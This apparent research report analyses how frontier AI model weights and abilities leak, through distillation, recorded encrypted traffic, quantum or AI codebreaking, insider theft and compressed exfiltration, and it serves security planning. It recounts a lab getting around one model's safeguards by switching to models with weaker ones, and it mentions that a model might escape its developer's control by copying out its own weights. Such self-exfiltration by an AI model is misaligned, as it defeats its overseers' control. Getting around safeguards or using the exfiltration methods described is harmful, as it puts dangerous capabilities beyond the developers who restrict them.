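Restricting one model is less effective if a competitor sells a similar one. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy hacking ability in particular. It turned public lists of software flaws into practice challenges and tried to have Fable solve them, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results and Z.ai gave up on Fable. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and to the leading model of another American company, which Anthropic doesn't name, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The agencies' advisory separately lists billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of the two models behind that spring's jump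 in hacking ability. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in hacking, apparently without any data from Mythos.

An unreleased model's abilities can also leak indirectly. Lambert notes that leading companies use internal models to write training data for the models they sell. Anyone who distils one of those public models then picks up some of what it learned from the internal one. Two rounds of copying presumably transfer much less than one, but the amount is unknown.

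Safeguards give a released model some protection against copying. A copier can't collect answers that the teacher refuses to give, so the most dangerous abilities should take longer to copy than ordinary ones, and keeping the weights secret protects them for longer. In Anthropic's experiments, however, a distilled student became more capable in biology and hacking without acquiring the teacher's safeguards, even when its training exchanges contained little about either subject, because better general reasoning helps across subjects.

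### What each route delivers

Distillation and theft both give an actor abilities that somebody else paid to develop, but they differ in almost every practical respect.

| | Distillation | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Good on the tasks the copier chose, weaker on broad knowledge and on anything the teacher refuses | Exact |
| Cost | Access, a capable student and the copier's own reinforcement learning | The break-in and chips to run the model |
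| Earliest start | When the copier can use the model | When training ends |
| Delay after that | Weeks to months | Days to weeks |
| The next model | Available through the same accounts | Needs another theft or a lasting foothold |

Buying the outputs is cheap. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the 4 billion tokens that sufficed for R1 would cost $100,000, and 100 billion would cost $2.5 million. Shared subscriptions, which the agencies say the companies bought in bulk, would lower the cost further. Having a student model good enough to learn from a frontier model is more expensive, and Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

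A criminal group can download a student model that someone else has published. If the group wants help with one narrow task and can get a commercial model to answer enough questions about it, it might do nearly as well by distilling that model as by stealing one, and at much less risk. If the commercial model reliably refuses the task, a stolen model could give the group help that it can't get through distillation, at least until someone publishes an equivalent model.

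Rival laboratories have less reason to steal a model that is already on sale, because they can train their own models on its outputs (distillation) with little risk of a serious diplomatic incident. They can collect outputs for as long as they can keep opening accounts, and switch to the model's successor on the day it is released, as MiniMax did. Stealing the weights would mostly save them time and give them a more complete copy of the model's abilities. They would gain the most by stealing the weights before release, when distillation is not an option.

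A laboratory that stole the weights could also use them to distil the model. It would have the teacher's full probabilities and complete reasoning, so it could use the original method of distillation, and no provider could filter the outputs or ban its accounts. It wouldn't need a national supply of chips. In the Kimi K3 test, two servers produced about 147 tokens a second. At that rate, twenty servers could generate 4 billion tokens in about a month, enough to train a smaller model that the laboratory could run at scale.

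## Recording encrypted weights now to decrypt them later

A thief who can't get usable weights may still be able to copy the encrypted weights and keep them until he can decrypt them. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". It worries governments because some of their information must stay secret for decades, and a future quantum computer could break much of today's encryption. Weights lose their value much sooner, so an encrypted copy will usually be worthless by the time such a computer exists. But the thief could also get the key within weeks, when the weights could still be valuable.

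### Capture, storage and decryption

The attacker captures the encrypted data, stores it, and decrypts it once that becomes possible. According to *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026), states record encrypted traffic by tapping fibre-optic cables, which triggers no alerts and leaves no trace.

An attacker can also divert traffic through a network he controls. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, describe two incidents that show how this could work. In April 2020, the Russian operator Rostelecom wrongly announced itself as the route to more than 8,000 blocks of internet addresses, including some of Google's and Amazon's, and their traffic went through Russia for about an hour. In June 2019, traffic for several large European mobile networks went through China Telecom for more than two hours. Either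 incident may have been accidental.

A thief could record encrypted weights when a developer sends a new model from the data centre where it was trained to the ones that will serve customers. A thief could also copy the encrypted file or its backups from cloud storage, or, in some servers, intercept the encrypted weights as they travel from the main processor to the AI chips. But the chips can only compute with decrypted weights, so a thief who can read their memory doesn't need to break any encryption.

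The thief needs nearly the whole file. A few lost packets would probably do little damage, because a model can tolerate some wrong numbers and further training can repair more, but a missing layer would make the model useless until someone retrained it. Developers can split a transfer this large over many connections and several cables, so a tap on one cable may catch only part of it. But a 1.56-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3's, passes through a 100-gigabit link in about two minutes. The thief also gets many chances, since the developer sends the same file to every site that runs the model.

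Storing one such file would cost about $30, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte. But an eavesdropper who can't tell weights from other encrypted data has to keep everything, and a busy 100-gigabit link carries about 1.1 petabytes a day. Storing each day's traffic would cost roughly $22,000 at the same price, which a state can easily afford but most criminal groups can't.

### Which part a quantum computer would break

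Encrypted connections combine two kinds of cryptography. A symmetric cipher, usually AES, scrambles the data with a secret key that both sides hold. The two sides first have to agree on that key over a line that somebody may be tapping, which they do using public-key cryptography, usually RSA or elliptic curves. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number (617 digits long in the common version, RSA-2048) into its two primes. Elliptic curves depend on a different problem that is also very hard for ordinary computers.

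A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and this lets it solve a few problems far faster than an ordinary computer. In 1994, Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let such a machine solve both the RSA and the elliptic-curve problems efficiently. A thief who had recorded a whole connection could run Shor's algorithm on the opening exchange, recover the AES key and decrypt the rest as the intended recipient did. This would almost certainly work on a good enough machine. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) used AI agents to write a computer-checked account of the attack.

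AES itself would hold up well against a quantum computer. The best general quantum method, Grover's algorithm, halves the effective key length. Mothukuri and Parizi calculate that AES-128 would drop from 128 bits of security to 64. AES-256 would still have 128 bits, so an attacker would need about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take around 10²² years at a billion steps a second.

For stored files, the danger therefore depends on how the developer protects the key. Cloud services usually encrypt a file with one key, then encrypt ("wrap") that key with a second one. If the second key is also an AES-256 key, a quantum computer would barely help someone who has copied the file. But if the developer wrapped the file's key with RSA, for example to send it to another company, a quantum computer could unwrap the key and so decrypt the file.

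The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which uses public-key methods based on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. NIST, the US standards body, has published several, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys. Switching to ML-KEM protects what a developer sends afterwards, but not recordings that a thief already has.

### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca gave a simple test for whether an organisation is changing its encryption quickly enough. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and Z the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. There is a problem if

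X + Y > Z

The organisation keeps sending data under the old encryption until year Y. The last of that data has to stay secret for another X years, until year X + Y. If the encryption breaks before then, an attacker who recorded the data can read it while it still has to be secret.

For most released models, X is about a year or less. For example, about 262 days after Claude Fable 5 finished training, an open-weight model came out that matched or beat it. With an X of 1 and a Y of 3, there is a problem if the encryption breaks within four years. Suppose it breaks after two years. Models sent in the first year are safe, because they are obsolete by the time anyone can read them. A thief could decrypt models sent in the second year while they were still valuable, and could read models sent in the third year as the developer sent them.

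Medical and diplomatic records are at much greater risk. With an X of 25 and the same Y, X + Y is 28, so even a quantum computer that arrives in 27 years could decrypt some records that still need to be secret. *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) calculates a deadline by subtracting the number of years the data must stay secret from the year a quantum computer arrives. If one arrives in 2036, the deadline for protecting 25-year secrets was 2011, while the deadline for weights that need a year of secrecy is 2035.

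Y doesn't matter for a recording that a thief makes today, because changing the encryption later can't protect data he already has. The test becomes X > Z.

| Years until the encryption breaks (Z) | Weights, whole changeover (X + Y = 4) | Weights recorded today (X = 1) | Records recorded today (X = 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Problem | Readable 6 months too early | Readable 24.5 years too early |
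| 2 | Problem | Safe | 23 years too early |
| 3.5 | Problem for models sent in the last 6 months | Safe | 21.5 years too early |
| 5 | No problem | Safe | 20 years too early |
| 10 | No problem | Safe | 15 years too early |
| 30 | No problem | Safe | Safe |

A Y of 3 is optimistic for many organisations. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* notes that replacing encryption in complex systems can take more than a decade. But 3 is now too high for the two companies whose weights are probably most worth stealing. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that both were bringing their changeover forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. If they manage it, Y is about seven months, and recorded weights with an X of 1 are at risk only if the encryption breaks before about July 2028.

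### How soon a quantum computer might arrive

The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 has fallen quickly, from a billion in 2012 to 20 million in 2019 and under a million in 2025 (Membrey 2026, *AI and encryption*). Membrey works for a company that sells post-quantum connections, but these figures are standard. The 2025 estimate, by Craig Gidney of Google, is for a machine that would take less than a week.

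Since then, researchers have proposed several ways to use far fewer qubits by assuming different or better hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses single atoms, which the machine can move so that any two can interact. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses superconducting circuits designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes assumptions closer to Gidney's and also discusses a design called Pinnacle, in which each qubit connects to ten others.

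| Hardware | Qubits to break RSA-2048 | Qubits to break a 256-bit elliptic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting, each qubit linked to four neighbours | Under 1 million, in under a week | About 500,000 |
| Superconducting, Pinnacle design | Under 100,000, in nearly a month | Under 100,000 |
| Movable atoms | 67,000 to 102,000 | 19,000 to 26,000 |
| Cat qubits | About 23,000, in 3.14 days | At most 30,000, in 1 hour |

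This table does not show a 40-fold improvement since Gidney. The estimate for cat qubits assumes that one kind of error never happens. The paper on cryptocurrencies argues that Pinnacle's extra connections could make it harder to build than a larger but simpler machine, and that using half a million qubits with four connections each is better understood and probably more feasible. The low figures do show that there are now several possible routes, of which only one has to work.

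Today's machines are much smaller. Google's Willow chip, from December 2024, has 105 qubits, and according to Membrey, the best machines with low enough error rates have hundreds. Mothukuri and Parizi cite an array of 6,100 atoms, but keeping that many atoms in a stable state is far easier than running days of error-free computation on them. Several manufacturers plan to have 100,000 or more qubits by the early 2030s. Machines of that size would meet some of the newer estimates if their qubits were good enough, but would fall well short of Gidney's.

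Experts also now expect a code-breaking quantum computer sooner than they did. The Global Risk Institute regularly surveys specialists, and their average estimate of the chance of one by 2034 rose from 17% in 2022 to 34% in 2024. In the latest survey that Membrey cites, they put the chance within ten years at between 28% and 49%, the highest so far.

If that risk were spread evenly over the decade, it would be roughly 3 to 7% a year. The chance that a machine able to decrypt today's recording of a model will exist within a year must be far lower, because nobody goes from hundreds of qubits to tens of thousands in a few months. If the average yearly risk stayed the same for 25 years, the total chance would be 56 to 81%, so somebody recording diplomatic cables today would have a good chance of reading them while they are still sensitive.

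Even after the machine exists, decrypting a recording will take time. Each modern connection uses a new key, so breaking one key doesn't decrypt what was sent over the others. If a developer had sent a model over a thousand separate connections, a machine that needs an hour for each key would take about six weeks to decrypt all of it. The owner could not use the machine for anything else during that time. A government with the first such machine would have many other recordings to decrypt, and would probably not give a year-old AI model high priority.

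Governments and companies have set deadlines for replacing vulnerable cryptographic methods well before most experts expect a quantum computer that can break them. NIST plans to phase out these methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google recommended in March finishing the switch by 2029. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a US executive order from June gives agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until 2031 to change digital signatures. These dates allow for the long life of government secrets and for how slowly large organisations change, so they are not forecasts of Z.

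### AI as a codebreaker

Everything so far assumes that only a quantum computer could break public-key encryption, an assumption that has looked much weaker since December 2026. On December 2, the US codebreaking agency, the NSA (2026), told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

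Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in their joint statement that they had separately made such discoveries while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and NIST's post-quantum standards do not have them. The companies are keeping their methods secret. US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but also saw no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

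Nobody has said publicly which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which most web connections use, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. His main evidence is that the NSA tells operators to look for these curves, while letting some systems keep RSA or a larger curve, P-384, for now. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. Older NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the advisory's list of algorithms would look much the same without a new attack.

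Hurst is right that the wording can't settle it. The two companies' behaviour is better evidence, because they know what their models found and have cut several years from an expensive project. They may partly be responding to the government's call, or expecting attacks to improve. Still, it would be unwise to assume that the elliptic curves protecting weights in transit are safe until a quantum computer arrives.

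For a thief who already has a practical attack, Z is zero, so a recording of a current model meets the condition X > Z. Other thieves would have to find the attack first. If they need a frontier model to find it, they have to wait until they can get one, and by then they have less need for the model they recorded. The spread of capabilities therefore shortens both X and Z.

This gives some protection, but not enough to rely on. A method of attack may fit in a few pages and leak much more easily than a terabyte of weights. A good mathematician who knows that a weakness exists may find it without AI. A rival state laboratory could also have a model excellent at mathematics but behind in hacking or biology, and use it to decrypt the recorded weights of a model that is better at those. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

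AI has made less progress against AES. In July, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had improved an attack on a weakened version of the cipher, but full AES remained unbroken. The same model took 60 hours to halve the effective key strength of HAWK, a signature scheme that is a candidate for a post-quantum standard and had survived two years of expert review. Mothukuri and Parizi's conclusion that language models fail completely against modern cryptography is now out of date, because it was based on tests of older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

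On November 30, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind the post-quantum encryption method ML-KEM. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of independent cryptographers, calculated that using it against even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, vastly more than older attacks, which are already impractical. However, the new attack scales better than older ones as one kind of lattice grows, which hints that better attacks may follow. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) recommends continuing the changeover to post-quantum encryption and using hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them.

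A developer who only wants to protect next year's model can treat ML-KEM as safe, but a hospital has to consider whether it will still be safe in 2050 and therefore has much more reason to want a hybrid.

### Secrets that outlast the model

A model that has memorised confidential data is an exception, because its weights have to stay secret for as long as the data does. Language models memorise parts of their training text, especially passages that are repeated many times, and someone with the weights can try unlimited prompts to extract that text. If a hospital trains a model on patient records that must stay secret for 25 years, a recording of the encrypted weights made today is a serious risk.

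The simplest way to avoid this is to keep such data out of the weights. A model can look up a confidential document when needed, and the developer can protect the document separately.

A spy who records an AI company's encrypted traffic to decrypt it later would probably gain more from customers' conversations than from the model weights that travel over the same links. Customers discuss their illnesses, lawsuits and business plans with AI models, and much of this will still be sensitive in decades. Conversations are also easier to collect because they are so much smaller. A conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up about 45 kilobytes as plain text, so more than 30 million would fit in the space of one Kimi K3. The spy doesn't need the complete set, since he can read each conversation without the others.

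The company's source code and research messages are somewhere in between. Training methods probably stay useful longer than weights, so X may be three or five years instead of one. Code is also small enough to capture in seconds. But an insight worth stealing today might well be published or rediscovered before a quantum computer could decrypt the recording.

*Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) supports treating these kinds of data differently. It ranks which systems an organisation should protect first by putting ordinary theft and later decryption on the same scale. In its case studies, the quantum threat is decisive only for a class of data that must, among other things, be long-lived and easy to record. For most systems, the quantum threat changes the ranking less than ordinary disagreement between analysts would. Ordinary weights are recordable but not long-lived, so they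 don't belong to this class.

### If progress stalls

X, the time weights need to stay secret, is short only because other developers keep catching up. If they stopped publishing weights and research slowed down, X could grow to many years. For example, if catch-up algorithmic progress fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, an actor with a tenth of the original developer's computation would need about 5.7 years to train an equivalent model, instead of 2.1. An actor who could never afford a training run might wait indefinitely for an equivalent model.

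An international agreement to halt the training of stronger models could have the same effect. The last models trained before the halt might remain the most capable for a decade, and governments would presumably discourage anyone from publishing equivalents. With an X of 10, the experts' estimate of 28 to 49% would apply to recordings made today. That risk would be frightening if the models were dangerous enough to justify the halt.

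The current pace of releases doesn't suggest that such a stall is near. But if a model stays valuable for longer than expected, its developer can't protect a recording that has already been made. This is the best reason to use post-quantum encryption for ordinary weights, especially for models too dangerous to release, whose X is hardest to predict.

### When the key turns up weeks later

A thief who can get the key to an encrypted file doesn't have to break the encryption. Suppose he copies an encrypted backup of a new model, perhaps because someone gave the wrong people access to a storage folder. The developer might not treat this as an emergency, since AES-256 is still secure. Six weeks later, the thief gets the key from a bribed employee, a password left in code or a flaw in the key-management software. He can then decrypt the weights while the model is still close to the frontier, so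 Z was six weeks.

In the earlier toy example, where the mean wait for a substitute is six months, this theft would add about 80% as much risk as a theft on day one. Decrypting the same file with a quantum computer after five years would add less than 0.01% as much. For weights, the quick version of the threat is far more dangerous than the slow version, which gets most of the attention.

Recording encrypted weights also gets around one of the better defences against theft, which is to limit how much data the most sensitive servers can send out. A terabyte transfer is easy to notice, but once an encrypted copy is outside, these limits no longer protect the model because the thief needs only the key. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, short enough for an employee to write on a scrap of paper.

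Changing keys does not by itself protect a stolen copy, because the old key still opens it even if the developer encrypts the file again with a new one. When a cloud service "rotates" its keys, it often replaces only the outer key and leaves the file's own key unchanged. If the developer destroys every copy of the old key before the thief gets it, the thief has to break AES-256 itself. A developer that finds an encrypted copy missing should therefore re-encrypt its own copies with a new key and destroy the old one within hours.

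Recorded connections are safer than stored files if a key is stolen later. Both ends make a temporary key for each connection and should delete it afterwards, so stealing the server's permanent key later doesn't open the recording. That protection fails if the software logs the temporary keys or generates them badly. An attacker who can interfere with a connection as it starts may also trick both ends into using an older, weaker method. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) warns of this risk in systems that support both old and new encryption.

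Keys can also leak through the hardware. A chip's timing, power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes. Mothukuri and Parizi describe neural networks that recovered a 128-bit AES key from a single measurement of a device's power use, even though the device had protections against this. Researchers have published a similar attack on an implementation of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM. These attacks usually require the attacker to be near the machine, and replacing RSA with post-quantum encryption does not stop them.

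## Insiders and intruders who take usable weights

An employee who can read the decrypted weights, or a hacker who has broken into the servers that run them, has no encryption to break and can use the model as soon as he has copied the file and got it running. Either may also be able to take the model before its release, when nearly all of its useful life remains.

Claude Fable 5 shows how much the date of a theft matters. An open-weight model caught up with it roughly 262 days after training ended, and Anthropic released it 114 days into that period. For a harm that depends on being ahead of rivals, stealing the weights on release day would have added only about a third as much risk as stealing them at the end of training.

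The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues for this reason that the models most worth stealing are the ones companies are still testing or use only for their own research.

### Five classes of attacker

In its 2024 study, RAND sorted attacks on AI companies into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. It then defined five security levels. Each level should stop attacks in the class with the same number and all lower classes.

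| Security level | Attacks it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million, or existing access to the company |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and similar institutions | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
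| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence agency can fall into two of them, depending on how badly it wants the model. A lone employee with no budget is in the same class as a crime syndicate because he already has access that the syndicate would need months to get.

RAND also listed 38 ways to steal weights, or to get part of the way there.

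| Category | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access controls | 4 | A backdoor in a security product |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Distilling the model |
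| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a cable |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

To decide which attacks each level has to stop, RAND interviewed 32 experts and scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each attack. It assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic security. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for states.

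The experts agreed that insiders are a major risk, and they largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do. They agreed much less about what states can do, so SL4 and SL5 rest on less certain judgements than the lower levels. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), who are writing detailed requirements for SL5, describe it only as security that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest states.

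### The levels companies have reached

Companies don't publish their security level, so the available figures are estimates by outsiders. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. A few might have started on SL4, and some were much further behind. She added that some weights were still on researchers' own computers and laptops, the kind of less secure copy that RAND warns about. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3.

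Thiergart co-leads a group that wants companies to be able to adopt SL5, so she has a reason to stress the shortfall. But the companies' own policies point to about the same level. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers theft by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques. As *AI companies aren't planning to secure* points out, this leaves out states that specifically target Anthropic, and Google DeepMind's planning stopped at SL4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some developers have made no public security commitments at all.

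Nobody seems close to SL5. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimated that reaching it could take five years of research and development. The task force that Thiergart co-leads expects AI systems to automate AI research before any company reaches SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. If that's right, the first models that could greatly speed up a thief's own research will be on servers that a determined state can probably break into.

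### Two insiders

States try to recruit employees of American AI companies and to place their own people there through deceptive applications for remote jobs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the commercial background checks most technology companies use are not enough to stop this. But the two best-documented insider cases at AI companies involve engineers who, as far as anyone has shown, acted to further their own careers, and neither case includes a proven theft of weights.

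Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Meanwhile, he was founding an AI company in China and telling investors he could copy Google's technology. In December 2023, about 19 months after the first uploads and less than two weeks before he resigned from Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

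A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge overturned the espionage convictions less than seven months later, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The theft convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison, less one day. The sentence also included two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Business Today gives his fine as $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500. Ding is appealing,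 and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The second case moved much faster. Xuechen Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and worked on its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on July 25, 2025, he renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to storage he controlled, and deleted logs to hide what he had done. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On August 11, 17 days after the copying, xAI discovered it in a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. The software had evidently recorded the transfer without stopping it.

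Li admitted the theft in a handwritten statement with his lawyer present, according to xAI. But he had changed the password of the most important account on the day xAI confronted him, and later said he couldn't remember the new one. The complaint lists model weights among xAI's trade secrets but doesn't specifically claim that Li took any. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that at a hearing in September he was accused of taking the "entire code base". The US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily ordered him to return xAI's confidential material and to list every device and account that had held it. xAI also sued OpenAI, but in June 2026 a judge dismissed that suit for the second time and didn't allow xAI to amend it again. She ruled that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft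 (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)).

Prosecution and lawsuits are too slow to protect weights. More than four years passed between Ding's first uploads and his sentence. If he had taken a model with a useful life of nine months, open-weight models would have caught up with it before he left Google. The possibility of prison may still deter other engineers, but a sentence of less than a year is a weak deterrent if a stolen model could be worth billions of dollars.

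Thiergart thinks companies should also treat their own AI systems as possible insiders. A model might try to escape its developer's control by copying its weights to an outside machine, and background checks don't help with that.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

As of December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented case up to December 2025, and no known incident since then meets that description. In both the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, somebody with an authorised copy passed it on, so neither was a break-in.

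The closest incident to a theft of weights in 2026 happened at Anthropic. In April, on the day the company gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach the model too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this perhaps the most significant of several recent lapses at the company. However, access through the developer's systems does not provide a copy of the weights. In 2023, a hacker obtained information about OpenAI's technology from the company's internal messages.

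The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of never became public. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the company might not know about it.

### Getting a large file out

An intruder who has reached the weights over a network still has to send them out. The transfer time is the size of the file divided by the rate at which he can send data without anyone noticing. A file the size of Kimi K3's takes three and a half hours at a gigabit a second, but 144 days at a megabit a second.

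A slow transfer gives the security team more time to notice the theft, and the model gets older while the intruder waits. For a model like Fable 5, a 144-day transfer would use up more than half of the 262 days in which the weights were worth stealing. But limits on outbound traffic do little against an employee who can plug in a hard drive.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) showed that these limits may also be weaker against intruders than they look. Companies normally compress a model only as far as they can while still running it efficiently. A thief doesn't need to run the compressed copy, so he can shrink it much further and repair the damage later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues estimate that compressing the weights 16 to 100 times could cut the time a theft takes from months to days.

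They also give a simple formula for the chance of success. If the developer has a probability p of detecting the intruder each day, and the transfer takes T days, he succeeds with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ

With a 1% chance of detection per day, a 144-day transfer succeeds about 23% of the time. Compressing the weights 16-fold shortens the transfer to nine days and raises the chance of success to 91%.

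The experiments don't yet show that this would work on a frontier model. The best result came from a small model with 1.5 billion weights, which lost 1.6% on MMLU after compression from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. A model with 7 billion weights, which got much less repair training, scored only 48.5 on MMLU at 1.52 bits. The 100-fold end of the range is based on how closely a larger model's compressed numbers matched the originals, and nobody repaired that model and tested it. Compression might also damage a rarer ability, such as writing exploits, even if the model's exam scores held up.

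Modern models also have less room for compression. Kimi K3 already stores most of its weights at 4 bits, so reducing them to 1.15 bits would shrink the file by a factor of about 3.5, and the 144-day transfer would still take about 41 days. But larger models seemed easier to compress in these experiments, so a developer shouldn't rely on file size alone.

Brown and colleagues favour a forensic watermark over the other defences they tried. This is a hidden pattern in the weights that lets a developer prove that a copy is its own. It is cheap and survives reasonably well when a thief alters the model. It doesn't prevent theft, and it can't help if the thief keeps the copy on private servers where the developer never sees it. A watermark is therefore most useful against people who want to publish or sell a stolen model, or governments that worry about getting caught, and much less useful against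 a state that secretly uses the model for its own hacking.

### One theft or three years of access

A single stolen weights file loses its value as other models catch up, but an intruder with lasting access to the developer's systems can replace it with each new model the developer finishes. That access might come from hidden software, stolen credentials or an employee who stays in the job.

Suppose a developer finishes and releases a new model every four months, and open-weight models match each one nine months after its training ends, roughly as happened with Fable 5. A thief who takes one model on the day it is finished has a better model than any open-weight one for nine months. For the other 27 months of the first three years after the theft, the stolen model is no better than one he could have downloaded.

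An intruder with access for the whole three years takes nine models, at months 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 32. His best model is never more than four months old, so he is always at least five months ahead of the public. After he loses access at month 36, the last model keeps him ahead until month 41. His advantage therefore lasts 41 months instead of nine. (Nine models with nine months each might suggest 81 months, but most of those months overlap.)

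The difference is larger for relative harms. The one-time thief's lead falls steadily from nine months to zero. The intruder's lead drops from nine months to five, then jumps back to nine with each new model, so it averages seven months. If the harm is proportional to the lead, the total for one theft is 9²/2, or 40.5. The total for three years of access is 264.5, about 6.5 times as much.

This weakens the argument that nobody will bother to steal a model that will be out of date within a year. If a state has to spend $100 million to get into a company but takes nine models, each one costs it about $11 million instead of $100 million. RAND similarly notes that states build hacking capabilities once and use them many times, so another attack costs them much less than one built from scratch.

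Limits on outbound traffic also reduce the intruder's lead. If each copy takes three months to transfer, his newest model is between three and seven months old, and his average lead falls from seven months to four. At a megabit a second, each transfer would take 144 days, which is longer than the four months between models, so he would fall further and further behind unless he skipped some of them. Compression would restore most of his lead.

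Someone who can access the weights for years can probably also steal algorithmic insights by reading the code and research messages on the same systems, and might be able to do damage. Thiergart argues that security would still matter if China caught up with the United States, because each side would then have more reason to sabotage the other's models. Sabotage remains a threat even if weights only need to stay secret for a short time, because an intruder who corrupts a training run doesn't need the model to stay valuable to him.

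### How long an intruder goes unnoticed

The three years in the example were an assumption. In practice, the number of models the intruder gets depends on how quickly the developer finds him. The table assumes that he gets in just as the developer finishes a model, and that he copies each model as soon as it is finished. The last column adds up his lead over time, as above, with one theft counting as 1.

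| Developer closes the access after | Models taken | Months ahead of public models | Total lead compared with one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 days, as long as xAI took to find the copying | 1 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 2 | 13 | 1.7 |
| 19 months, from Ding's first uploads to his last month at Google | 5 | 25 | 3.8 |
| 36 months | 9 | 41 | 6.5 |

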